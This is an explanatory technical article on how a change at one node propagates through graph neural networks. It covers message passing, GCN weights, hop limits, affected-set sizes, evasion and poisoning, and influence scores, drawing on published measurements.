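# How a change at one node spreads through a graph neural network

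## What a graph neural network computes and what counts as a perturbation

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) and the links between pairs of them (edges). It computes its prediction for a node from that node's data and the data of the nodes around it. GNNs recommend products, forecast traffic, flag fraud and estimate the properties of molecules. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey of twelve fields, describes them as the default model for data with relational structure.

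Because each prediction draws on neighbouring nodes, a change to one node can alter the prediction for another. *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Twitter, where a network classifies accounts as valid or invalid using the words in their posts and the connections between them. One account publishes a post that an attacker has worded to fool the network. The network then classifies a second account, previously classified as valid, as invalid, although its owner has changed nothing and the two accounts are not directly connected. If a platform relied on such a network to find malicious users, a harmless user could lose an account this way, or a racist post could stay up.

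If a trained classifier treats its inputs as independent, altering a photograph can change only that photograph's label. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) began the study of attacks on graph neural networks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They thought the links between nodes might make a prediction harder to upset, because it rests on many nodes, or might let one manipulated node disturb many predictions.

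### Graphs, features and layers

The adjacency matrix A records the edges of a graph. Its entry A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. A node's neighbours are the nodes it shares an edge with, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. A hop is one step along an edge. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it, and these lists are the rows of the matrix X.

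In Cora, a widely used network of scientific papers, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each paper has 1,433 binary features, each marking whether a particular word occurs in it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, ignored the direction of the citations, and most later work on Cora has done the same. A change to one paper can therefore affect the papers it cites as well as those that cite it.

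A GNN processes the graph in layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every node, called the node's representation at that layer. The starting representation is the node's features.

### Message passing

In one layer, every node updates its representation from those of its neighbours. This step is called message passing. In the notation of Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, the update at layer ℓ has two parts:

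$$a_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(\ell)}\left(\{h_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(\ell)}\left(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\, a_v^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here h_v is the representation of node v, and N(v) is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE merges the neighbours' vectors into a single vector a_v, and COMBINE merges a_v with the node's previous representation. All nodes update together, so a change spreads by at most one hop per layer.

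*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme of this kind. Their version always sums the messages, but a message may also depend on the receiving node and on edge data, such as the type of a chemical bond.

Bahi points out that, across the family, the order of a node's neighbours does not affect the result and every node uses the same update function. A false feature therefore goes through the same arithmetic as a true one.

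The function that merges the neighbours' vectors is the aggregator. Four kinds are common:

- The mean averages the neighbours' vectors, usually with the node's own vector among them.
- The sum adds the vectors up; the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) works this way.
- The maximum keeps the largest value in each coordinate, an option in the model GraphSAGE.
- Attention takes a weighted average, with weights that the network computes from the representations at the two ends of each edge; the Graph Attention Network (GAT) introduced it to graphs.

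How strongly a change at one neighbour shows in the merged vector depends on this choice.

### The graph convolutional network

Most of the experiments and much of the theory concern the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. One of its layers computes

$$H^{(\ell)} = \sigma\left(M H^{(\ell-1)} W^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad M = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

H^(ℓ) is the matrix of all representations after layer ℓ, one row per node, and H^(0) is X. Ã is the adjacency matrix with an added edge from every node to itself, so that each node keeps part of its own representation. D̃ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's degree plus one for the self-edge. W^(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights shared by all nodes. The function σ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

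M is the propagation matrix. Its entry M_ij is the weight that node i gives to node j in one layer. Row i lists what node i takes in, and column i lists what it sends out. For two neighbours with degrees d_i and d_j the GCN's weight is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}$$

and for two different nodes without an edge it is zero. With the mean as aggregator, M_ij would be 1/(d_i+1), which depends only on the receiving node.

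Suppose a graph has three nodes in a row, a–b–c, each with a single feature equal to 0, and every learned weight is 1. The edge between a and b has weight 1/√6, or about 0.41, and the edge from a to itself has weight 1/2. If the feature of a changes to 1, then after one layer the representation of a is 0.5, that of b is 0.41 and that of c is still 0. In the second layer, c receives 0.41 times b's 0.41, or about 0.17, so the change reaches a node two hops away at a sixth of its original size.

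The mixing that lets a change spread also makes these networks accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, a 2018 paper, compared a two-layer GCN with a two-layer network that has no access to the edges. The GCN was 79.8% accurate and the other network 55.9%. Removing the edges would stop the spread but make the network much less accurate.

### From representation to prediction

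For classification, the last layer has as many outputs as there are classes. The final representation of a node is then a list of raw scores, one per class, known as logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The full two-layer GCN is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(M\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(M X W^{(1)}\right) W^{(2)}\right)$$

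where row v of Z holds the class probabilities of node v. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is also the one with the largest logit.

The margin is the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. With logits of 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, the probabilities are about 65%, 29% and 5%, and the margin is 0.8. A perturbation flips the prediction only if it closes that gap. Softmax divides the exponential of each of a node's logits by the same total, so the gap between two logits equals the gap between the logarithms of their probabilities. Zügner and colleagues therefore drop softmax from their attack and work on the logits directly.

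Some networks predict a quantity, such as traffic speed at a road sensor. They have no classes or margin, so the damage from a change is the size of the error it causes.

Training sets the weight matrices W. Kipf and Welling trained their network on the labels of only 20 papers per class, adjusting the weights until it assigned high probabilities to those labels. During training, the graph also contained the features and edges of all the other papers, including those on which they later tested the network.

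### What can change at one node

The perturbed node is the node whose data changes, and a target node is one whose prediction we observe. Papers on attacks usually call them the attacker and the victim. Zügner and colleagues call an attack direct when the two are the same node and an influencer attack when they differ, and only an influencer attack tests whether a change spreads.

The simplest perturbation alters a node's features. It changes one row of X and, at least in a GCN, leaves M unchanged. In Cora and in CiteSeer, another network of papers, the features are zeros and ones, so the smallest possible change is adding or removing one word. Finkelshtein and colleagues let their attack change at most 1% of the features in these two datasets. This limit still allows large changes to a paper's features. In Cora it is 14 words, and the average paper contains only about 19 of the listed words.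 In CiteSeer it is 37 words, and the average is about 33. The attack usually needs fewer changes than the limit allows.

Adding or removing an edge changes that edge's entry in M and the weights of the other edges at both ends. For example, if a node with three neighbours gains a fourth, its degree rises and the GCN weight on each of its existing edges falls by about 11%. An edge perturbation therefore always affects two nodes directly, and Zügner and colleagues count it as the attacker's if at least one of those nodes belongs to the attacker.

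A perturbation can also delete or inject whole nodes. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, define deletion as the removal of a node together with its features and all its edges. In a GCN, deleting a node therefore raises the weights on its former neighbours' remaining edges. Injection adds a new node with any features and edges the attacker chooses. *PEANUT* (2026) presents an injection attack and describes injection as the more practical threat because the attacker need not tamper with existing records. Opening a new account, for example, is easier than editing someone else's. Injection leaves the existing edges in place, but in a GCN it changes their weights at the nodes where the new node attaches.

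Papers measure the size of a perturbation in different units. Zügner and colleagues add up the individual feature entries and edges that change, so ten altered words count as ten changes. Li and colleagues count a node with altered features once, no matter how many of its features change. A limit of ten changes in one paper may therefore be far looser than a limit of ten in another.

### Accidents and attacks

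A faulty sensor, a misread word or a missing citation perturbs a graph by accident. An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to cause a wrong prediction. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) treats noisy features and wrong edges as adversarial perturbations too. This is fair as far as the arithmetic goes, since identical changes have identical effects whatever their origin.

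An attacker searches the permitted changes for a harmful one, often using the network's derivatives, while an accidental change is not aimed at the margin of any particular node. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) therefore tests randomly added edges separately from edges selected by attack algorithms. An attack's success rate shows what can go wrong within a given limit, but ordinary errors of the same size would not necessarily flip predictions at that rate.

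Papers differ on what makes an attack "targeted". Finkelshtein and colleagues call an attack targeted if it forces the victim into a particular class. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) calls an attack targeted if it aims at a particular node, and non-targeted if it aims to lower accuracy across the whole test set.

### Evasion and poisoning

The timing of a change matters as well. In evasion the change comes after training, and the network's weights stay as they were. In poisoning the change comes before training, and the network learns its weights from the altered data. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) writes an evasion attack as

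$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_\theta(\hat{G})\right)$$

where G is the clean graph, Φ(G) is the set of altered graphs that the rules permit, f_θ is the network with its learned weights θ, and the loss L_atk is large when the attack succeeds. The weights θ come from training on G. A poisoning attack has the same aim, but θ comes from training on the altered graph Ĝ, so every candidate change calls for a new set of weights. That makes good poisoning attacks much harder to compute.

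Under evasion, a change in a message-passing network can spread only from neighbour to neighbour. Under poisoning, it can also alter the weight matrices, which all nodes share, and so affect predictions at nodes with no path to the perturbed one. Statements about how many hops a change can travel therefore assume fixed weights.

Zügner and colleagues doubt that evasion is realistic in the usual experiments on a single graph, because the test nodes are already present during training and a change to them would normally enter the next round of training. This objection is weaker for a deployed network, such as one that screens social-media accounts, because posts arrive between training runs. Finkelshtein and colleagues study evasion in that situation.

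### The citation datasets

Three citation networks recur in the experiments: Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. In each, the task is to predict a paper's subject class. The figures in the last row below come from Abbahaddou, and the rest come from Kipf and Welling and from Finkelshtein and colleagues.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Average degree | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
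| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Labelled nodes for training | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Share of edges within one class | 81% | 74% | 80% |

Averaging over neighbours works so well on these graphs partly because a high share of edges connect nodes of the same class. PubMed's features are word frequencies, so a perturbation can change them by small amounts, whereas the features in Cora and CiteSeer only record whether a word is present.

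Node degrees vary considerably around these averages. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* that most nodes in citation networks have few connections, while a few hubs have many. All three graphs are also sparse compared with the Twitter social network graph of Finkelshtein and colleagues, which has 95,415 nodes and an average degree of 45.6.

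Zügner and colleagues used Cora-ML, which is a different dataset from Cora despite the similar name. They kept only its largest connected part, which has 2,810 nodes and an average degree of about 5.7. They reduced CiteSeer in the same way, to 2,110 nodes.

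## Which predictions a change at one node can reach

### One hop per layer

Suppose the features of one node, u, change while the edges and the learned weights stay the same. In the first layer, each node computes its representation from its own features and those of its neighbours, so only the representations of u and its neighbours can change. In the second layer, the change can reach nodes two hops away, because their neighbours' representations may have changed. Each further layer extends the change by at most one hop. After L layers, every node more than L hops from u has exactly the representation it would have had without the change.

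The GCN's formula gives the same limit. The weight matrices and the ReLU act on each node's row separately, so only the propagation matrix M mixes nodes. Over L layers, a change at u can reach v only through a chain of L nonzero entries of M, one per layer, that leads from u to v. Self-edges can fill places in the chain, so nodes closer than L hops are also within reach. If v is more than L hops away, no such chain exists and the entry of M^L for v and u is zero. On five nodes in a row, a–b–c–d–e, a change at a can reach b and c in a two-layer network, but the logits of d and e stay exactly the same.

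This limit does not depend on the size of the change or on which of the four common aggregators the network uses. It shows which nodes a change could reach, but not how much of the change reaches them. With a maximum aggregator, a change may stop at the first neighbour.

Much of the evidence on how far a change reaches comes from engineers who run GNNs on constantly changing graphs, such as social networks and payment records, and need to know which predictions to recompute after each update. *RIPPLE++* (Naman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows each update outward hop by hop and does not recompute the rest of the graph.

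### Receptive field and affected set

A node's receptive field is the set of nodes whose features can affect its prediction, and its affected set is the set of nodes whose predictions it can affect. The two sets are the same in an undirected graph, because if u is within L hops of v, then v is within L hops of u. Most work on Cora treats the graph as undirected.

In a directed graph, messages follow the direction of the edges, so a node's receptive field contains the nodes up to L steps upstream, and its affected set contains those up to L steps downstream. The two sets can differ widely. In a social network, for example, messages might pass from each account to its followers. With a one-layer graph neural network, an account that follows ten others and has a million followers then has a receptive field of 11 nodes, counting itself, and an affected set of 1,000,001. Averaged over all nodes,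 the two sets have the same size, because node A is in node B's receptive field exactly when B is in A's affected set. But even if every prediction depends on only a few nodes, a single node can affect a very large number of predictions.

The distinction also affects how much work an update takes. Recomputing a node's prediction from scratch requires its whole receptive field. For a node at the edge of the affected set, that field can extend another L hops, so the system reads data up to 2L hops from the change, even though the change alters nothing more than L hops away. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *Incremental GNN Embedding Computation on Streaming Graphs* that this method processed 2.9 to 22.2 times as many edges as the affected part of the graph contained, and that between 65% and 95% of the work went into results that had not changed.

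### Changes to edges

*RIPPLE* (Naman and Simmhan, 2025) compares where the effects of a changed feature and a new edge start to spread in a directed graph. If the features of node u change, every node that receives messages from u can change in the first layer. If u instead gains an edge to v, only v can change in that layer, because the other nodes downstream of u receive the same messages as before. The effect then spreads from v through the remaining layers.

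Naman and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network that uses sum aggregation on five nodes, A to E. When they add an edge from C to A, the representation of A changes in the first layer. The representations of B and D, which receive messages from A, change in the second. The predictions for C and E stay the same, although C is one end of the new edge.

An edge change reaches one hop further in a GCN than with sum aggregation, because a GCN's weights depend on degree. If node a in the row a–b–c gains an edge to a new node x, its degree rises from 1 to 2, and the weight on a in b's update falls from 0.41 to 0.33. Unless a's features are all zero, this can change b's representation in the first layer, even though b still has the same neighbours with the same features. The change can then reach c in the second layer. With sum aggregation, b would not change until the second layer,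 and c not until the third.

Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, use a formula for the weights that shows when this happens:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_i^{\,\beta}\, d_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Here w_ij is the weight that node i gives to its neighbour j, the degrees d_i and d_j include the self-edge, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Setting β to 1/2 gives the GCN's weights. For any β below 1, the weight depends on the sender's degree, so a new edge affects all existing neighbours of either endpoint in the first layer. Setting β to 1 gives the mean, where the weight depends only on the receiver's degree, so the new edge doesn't affect those neighbours until the second layer.

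In an L-layer GCN, changing an edge can affect predictions up to L hops from either endpoint. Removing an edge between u and v can therefore alter predictions L hops from v, which may be L + 1 hops from u. Deleting a node can also affect predictions L + 1 hops away, because it lowers the degrees of all the node's former neighbours. Adding an edge can reach further, since the new neighbour may lie in a distant part of the graph and bring its whole neighbourhood within range. Only changes to a node's features are always limited to L hops from that node, measured on the original graph.

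### Estimating the size of the affected set

A rough estimate needs only the degree d and the number of layers L. Suppose every node in an undirected graph has d neighbours and no two routes out of u ever meet. Then u has d neighbours, each of them leads to d − 1 new nodes, and so on. The affected set, including u itself, has

$$1 + d\left[1 + (d-1) + (d-1)^2 + \dots + (d-1)^{L-1}\right]$$

nodes. With Cora's average degree of 3.9, this gives about 16 papers for two layers and 49 for three. With the average degree of 45.6 in the Twitter graph of Finkelshtein and colleagues, it gives about 2,080 accounts for two layers and 92,800 for three, which is nearly all of the 95,415 accounts in the graph.

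In real graphs, the affected set can be smaller or larger than this estimate. Overlapping neighbourhoods make it smaller. For example, in a group of 11 nodes all connected to one another, each node has ten neighbours, so the estimate for two layers is 101 nodes, but the true number is 11.

Hubs make the affected set larger. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours that have no other edges. The average degree is just under 2, which gives an estimate of about 5 nodes for two layers, but a change at any node can reach all 101 through the hub. The estimate is too low because a hub is a neighbour of many nodes and so lies on many routes. Averaged over all starting nodes, the number of two-step routes that do not turn back is the mean of d(d − 1), where d is a node's degree, so a hub contributes almost the square of its degree to the total.

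Hubs of this kind are common. *InkStream* (Wu, Li and Mitra, 2023) lists a largest degree of 171 for PubMed, where the average is 4.5. In its version of a graph from the discussion site Reddit, one of the 232,965 nodes has 21,657 neighbours, so a change to that node could reach 9% of the graph in a single layer. *D3-GNN* (Guliyev, Haldar and Ferhatosmanoglu, 2024) reports that hubs take part in most of the computation when a graph changes.

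Wang and colleagues allow for these effects by replacing the degree with a growth factor, the average number of nodes that each affected node adds per layer. This factor has to be measured because it varies with the size of the graph, the spread of its degrees and the location of the updates. Getting the exact answer for a particular node requires searching every node within L hops downstream.

### Measured sizes

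Naman and colleagues measured affected sets with a three-layer network on two public graphs. Arxiv is a citation network of 169,000 papers with an average degree of 6.9. Products is a network of 2.5 million online retail items with an average degree of 50.5. They removed a random 20% of the nodes and edges, trained on the rest, and applied a stream of updates. The stream mixed feature changes with additions and deletions of nodes and edges, in proportions taken from a Facebook workload.

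Naman and Simmhan had made the same kind of measurement a year earlier. The node counts in the table are the reported percentages multiplied by the number of nodes in each full graph.

| Measurement | Graph | One update | Batch of 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naman and colleagues | Arxiv | 0.06% (about 100 nodes) | 2.2% (about 3,700) |
| Naman and colleagues | Products | 0.7% (about 17,500) | about 37% (about 925,000) |
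| Naman and Simmhan | Arxiv | 0.1% (about 170) | about 4% (about 6,800) |
| Naman and Simmhan | Products | 4% (about 100,000) | about 80% (about 2 million) |

Products has about seven times the average degree of Arxiv, but in the 2026 measurement a single update affected about 170 times as many nodes. An estimate from degree and depth suggests growth of that order. If each node passes a change on to d others, then in three layers a feature change reaches 1 + d + d² + d³ nodes and a new edge reaches 1 + d + d². This gives 384 and 56 nodes for Arxiv, and about 131,000 and 2,600 for Products. The 2026 figures, which are for a mixture of updates, fall between the two estimates for each graph.

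A hundred updates affect far fewer than a hundred times as many nodes as one update does. If the sets of affected nodes had not overlapped, the 2026 shares would have risen to 6% in Arxiv and 70% in Products. If the sets had been random, chance overlaps would have reduced these to about 5.8% and 50%. The measured shares were lower still, at 2.2% and 37%, so the updates must have repeatedly reached the same nodes, probably well-connected ones with large receptive fields.

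The 2025 shares are all higher, and the share for a single update in Products is almost six times as high. Naman and Simmhan used a different model, removed only 10% of the edges and no nodes, and made a third of their updates feature changes, which reach further than edge changes. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, but neither paper measures their effects separately. The share for a given graph therefore remains uncertain, and estimates can differ several-fold even when the number of layers is fixed.

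Wang and colleagues worked with larger batches and counted edges instead of nodes. Updating 0.1% of a graph's edges typically affected between 2.5% and 15% of the graph.

For other numbers of layers, Naman and colleagues report processing speeds but not how many nodes were affected. On Products, in batches of 1,000, their system handled about 3,100 updates a second with two layers and 41 with four. They attribute this 76-fold slowdown to rapid growth in the number of affected nodes, which can eventually include the whole graph. Speed measures the spread only indirectly, because it also depends on how long each affected node takes to process. Wu and colleagues measured the spread directly in 2023 and found that the affected area could be under 1% of the graph for shallow networks but as much as 80% at five hops.

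The hop limit thus strongly restricts which predictions a change can reach in a network of two or three layers on a sparse graph such as Arxiv. On a dense graph, changes at a few nodes can reach a large part of the graph with even three layers.

### What breaks the hop limit

The limit assumes that nodes exchange information only along edges and that the number of layers is fixed. Several common designs depart from this.

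Batch normalisation and graph normalisation rescale each node's representation using the mean and spread over many nodes at once. If one representation among n changes by some amount, the mean changes by 1/n of that amount, and the rescaled value of every node can change with it, however far the node is from the original change. Wu and colleagues excluded both from their system for this reason and switched off normalisation in their experiments. Batch normalisation has this effect only when the network computes the mean and spread from the current data. Standard implementations store both during training and reuse them at prediction time, so a later change at one node cannot affect them.

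A virtual node is an extra node connected to every other node so that information can cross the graph quickly. It puts any two nodes within two hops of each other, so a change at one node reaches the virtual node in one layer and can reach every prediction in the next.

In a graph transformer that uses attention over all nodes, a change at one node can reach every other node in one layer. Each node takes a weighted average over the entire graph, and the weights come from a softmax, so none of them is exactly zero. M therefore has no zero entries, and the affected set of every node is the whole graph. A graph attention network also uses a softmax, but only over a node's neighbours. A change at one neighbour can alter the weights on the others, but it reaches no additional nodes in that layer, so the hop limit still holds.

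The network of Banihashem and colleagues has no fixed number of layers. It repeats one step until the values settle:

$$z = F\left(\alpha s + (1-\alpha) W z\right)$$

Here s holds the inputs, z the node values and W the weights w_ij given above, and F is a function such as the ReLU. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its own input each node keeps. Each repetition carries a change one hop further, so the change can eventually reach any node with a path to the perturbed one. It shrinks as it spreads, and most distant changes are too small to matter. When the graph changes, the algorithm passes on only changes above a chosen tolerance, which keeps the computation small and the error at each node below a known bound.

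Some tasks also widen the reach of a change. A prediction for a whole graph, such as the energy of a molecule, is computed by pooling the representations of all the graph's nodes, so every node can affect it. In a traffic model that feeds its forecasts back in as inputs, a change can spread another L hops with each forecast.

Some systems save time by using only a random selection of each node's neighbours. Naman and colleagues point out that predictions then vary from run to run even if the graph stays the same. This variation can make a change appear to spread past the limit when it has not. An experiment on how far a change spreads must therefore use all neighbours or keep the same sample before and after the change.

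### The route through retraining

The hop limit also fails under poisoning, because retraining on perturbed data can move the shared weight matrices.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, separated this route from message passing. They consider the insertion or deletion of a single edge and ask how it changes some quantity f, such as the average loss on a set of validation nodes. The effect is a sum of two terms:

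$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f \cdot \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}}_{\text{parameter shift}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial A} \cdot \frac{dA}{d\epsilon}}_{\text{message propagation}}$$

The number ε sets the strength of the edit, and θ* is the learned weights after the network has adapted to it. The parameter-shift term measures the effect of the change in weights while the graph stays fixed. The message-propagation term measures the effect of changing the edge under the original weights, so it covers the spread that the hop limit restricts. Earlier methods for estimating such effects in GNNs counted only the parameter shift.

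Heo and colleagues computed both terms for many edges and three quantities: the validation loss, a measure of how strongly distant nodes affect each other, and a measure of how much neighbouring representations differ. The two terms were similar in size and almost uncorrelated (−0.07, 0.01 and −0.09). An experiment with fixed weights can therefore miss an effect about as large as the one it measures, and the measured effect is almost no help in estimating the missed one.

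When a four-layer GCN was adapted to edited versions of Cora, the predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.88 for the validation loss and 0.94 and 0.95 for the other two measures. This is good support for the method, but all three measures are totals or averages over many nodes, so they don't show how the effect of the parameter shift is distributed among individual predictions or how many predictions it flips.

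The adaptation was also milder than ordinary retraining. Heo and colleagues started from the original weights and penalised changes to them, because the random starting weights in such networks can affect the result more than a single item of data does. After retraining from a new random start, a distant prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. Only comparing runs with the same starting weights, or averaging over many runs, can separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the starting weights.

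A perturbation can change the trained weights only if the perturbed node lies in the receptive field of at least one labelled training node. In the formula of Heo and colleagues, the parameter shift is a sum over all labelled training nodes, and a node contributes nothing if the edit leaves its output unchanged. In a two-layer GCN on Cora, each receptive field contains about 16 papers, so the receptive fields of the 140 labelled papers would cover about 2,270 of the 2,708 papers if none overlapped. A feature change inside these receptive fields can change the weights and so affect every prediction in the graph. A feature change outside them leaves the weights unchanged, provided that training starts from the same weights and does not use other labelled nodes to decide when to stop.

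Deployed systems often combine the two routes. Wu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the operator retrains the model at fixed intervals and keeps the same weights in between. Until the next retraining, a false feature can alter only predictions within L hops of its node. If it is still in the data when the model is retrained, it can alter the rest.

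## How much of the change arrives at each node

### The influence score

A node within the hop limit may receive almost all of a change or almost none. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced a measure of the amount, the influence score. It rests on derivatives. The derivative of one entry of a target node's final representation with respect to one input feature of another node is the rate at which the entry moves when the feature changes slightly. The matrix of all these derivatives for a target v and a perturbed node u is called the Jacobian, and the influence score is the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

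$$I(v,u) = \sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial h_{v,i}^{(L)}}{\partial h_{u,j}^{(0)}}\right|$$

In a GCN on Cora, each paper has 7 logits and 1,433 features, so the score for one pair of papers is the sum of 10,031 derivatives.

Dividing by the total over all possible sources gives the influence distribution of v:

$$I_v(u) = \frac{I(v,u)}{\sum_w I(v,w)}$$

If I_v(u) is 0.3, then u's features account for 30% of v's total sensitivity to the graph's features. Dividing by the total removes the overall size of the response, so two targets can both have a share of 0.3 for u even if one responds a hundred times as strongly as the other.

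### A sum over walks

The Jacobian splits into one contribution for each route that a change can take. With representations written as columns, one layer of a GCN or of a network with mean aggregation computes

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j M_{vj}\, W^{(\ell)\top} h_j^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

The ReLU σ has a slope of 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative, so it works like a gate that either passes a small change or blocks it. Let G_v^(ℓ) be the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros for node v at layer ℓ. The chain rule then gives

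$$\frac{\partial h_v^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} = G_v^{(\ell)}\, W^{(\ell)\top} \sum_j M_{vj}\, \frac{\partial h_j^{(\ell-1)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}$$

The derivatives on the right have the same form, one layer down. Applying the rule to them again and again leads to layer 0, where the derivative is the identity matrix for u itself and zero for every other node. What remains is a sum over walks:

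$$\frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} = \sum_{w_0 = u,\,\dots,\,w_L = v}\;\; \prod_{\ell=L}^{1} M_{w_\ell w_{\ell-1}}\, G_{w_\ell}^{(\ell)}\, W^{(\ell)\top}$$

A walk here is a sequence of L steps from u to v, each of which follows an edge or stays at the same node through a self-edge. Its contribution is the product of the edge weights along it, the learned weight matrices and the gates at the nodes it passes through. If the last layer has no ReLU, as in the usual GCN, that layer's gates are all open.

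In the row a–b–c, now with mean aggregation, two layers and every learned weight equal to 1, a change at a can reach b by two walks. It can stay at a and then move to b, which contributes 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or move to b and stay there, which contributes 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The derivative for b is therefore 5/18, or about 0.28. Only one walk leads from a to c, contributing 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If b's gate in the first layer is closed, the two walks that are at b after that layer contribute nothing. The derivative for b then falls to 1/6 and the derivative for c to zero, although c is still within reach.

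Without the gates, the weight matrices are the same for every walk, so the Jacobian is the entry of M^L for v and u times one fixed matrix. The influence distribution then depends only on the graph and the number of layers. *From Message-Passing to Linearized Graph Sequence Models* (2026) applies this to a model whose first stage uses powers of a graph matrix to mix features and has no activation function. In that model, a node's share of the influence is exactly its entry in the relevant row divided by the row's total.

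The paper also compares ordinary walks with walks that cannot immediately go back along the edge they just used. If every node has d neighbours, d^k ordinary walks of k steps start at each node, but only d(d − 1)^(k−1) of them never reverse in this way. For a target k hops away along a single route, banning reversals therefore multiplies its share of the influence by (d/(d − 1))^(k−1), which is about 5 when d = 3 and k = 5. In an ordinary message-passing network, much of the influence that could have reached distant nodes stays on walks that go back and forth nearby.

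### The random-walk theorem

With the gates in place, the exact Jacobian depends on the features of every node along the way. Xu and colleagues simplified this by treating the gates as random. A path through the network's computation specifies a node and a coordinate of its representation at each layer. Their assumption is that every such path is open with the same probability ρ. The expected Jacobian is then

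$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\right] = \rho\,(M^L)_{vu}\; W^{(L)\top}\cdots W^{(1)\top}$$

Only (M^L)_vu depends on the two nodes, so ρ and the learned weights cancel when the scores are turned into shares. With mean aggregation, the weights in row v of M are the step probabilities of a random walker at v, who stays put or moves to one of the neighbours, each with equal probability. (M^L)_vu is then the probability that a walker who starts at v is at u after L steps. By the theorem, the influence distribution of v is, in expectation, the distribution of this L-step random walk. The walk runs from the target to the source, opposite to the direction in which the change spreads.

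The GCN's weights give nearly the same result as the mean. Multiplied along any walk, the two sets of weights differ only by a factor that depends on the degrees of the first and last nodes. For a given target, each source's share is proportional to its random-walk probability divided by √(*d* + 1), where *d* is the source's degree, so hubs have somewhat less influence than they do under the mean.

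The proof has a small gap because it computes the expected Jacobian, while the score sums absolute values. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel in the expectation but not in the score. *BANGS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing which nodes to label, avoids the problem by defining the score from the expected Jacobian.

The assumption that every path is equally likely to be open matters more, because in a trained network the gates depend on the features. A coordinate that responds to words about genetics will tend to be open at genetics papers and closed at others, so walks through the two groups will not be open equally often. The proof in *Multi-Label Node Classification with Label Influence Propagation* (2026) still makes this assumption.

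Xu and colleagues checked the theorem by training GCNs with two, four and six layers on Cora. For several nodes, they drew heat maps of the influence distribution and the random-walk distribution from the same node, and judged the two to be close. The maps do look alike, but they are weak evidence because the comparison gives no numerical measure of agreement, covers only a few nodes, and uses a single colour for all shares above 0.2. The trained networks also used the GCN's weights, while the random walk used the mean's. Xu and colleagues give this difference as a reason for the discrepancies at nodes of very high degree. A second comparison, for GCNs with connections that carry each node's representation past a layer, used a random walk with an extra 0.4 probability of staying at the current node. Xu and colleagues chose that value to make the maps comparable, so the match is partly a result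 of that choice.

Later measurements show that training does change the distribution. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, computed the average distance of a node's sources, weighted by their influence:

$$\hat\rho_v = \sum_u I_v(u)\, d(v,u)$$

where d(v,u) is the number of hops between the two nodes. For a plain GCN, the theorem makes this number a property of the graph and the number of layers, so it should stay the same during training. On a task that classifies regions of images, it rose in every network tested, mostly in the first few passes through the data, and message-passing networks ended at 2 to 3 hops. On two tasks with peptide molecules, the message-passing networks settled at about 1 hop, and in one case the average distance fell during training. Some of this movement may come from parts of the networks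 that the theorem does not cover, such as separate weights for a node's own representation. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the graph alone determines where influence comes from.

*Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) found large differences in accuracy between networks with the same reach. Each network had to copy one of five labels from one node in a row to another node some distance away. The networks trained on distances of 2 to 10 hops, and several could reach up to 20. Nearly all were at least 99.6% accurate at the trained distances. At 15 hops, four of the networks with a reach of 20 had dropped to about 20%, which is chance, while another with the same reach was still 95% accurate at 20 hops. Where accuracy had dropped, changing the label at the source no longer reliably changed the prediction.

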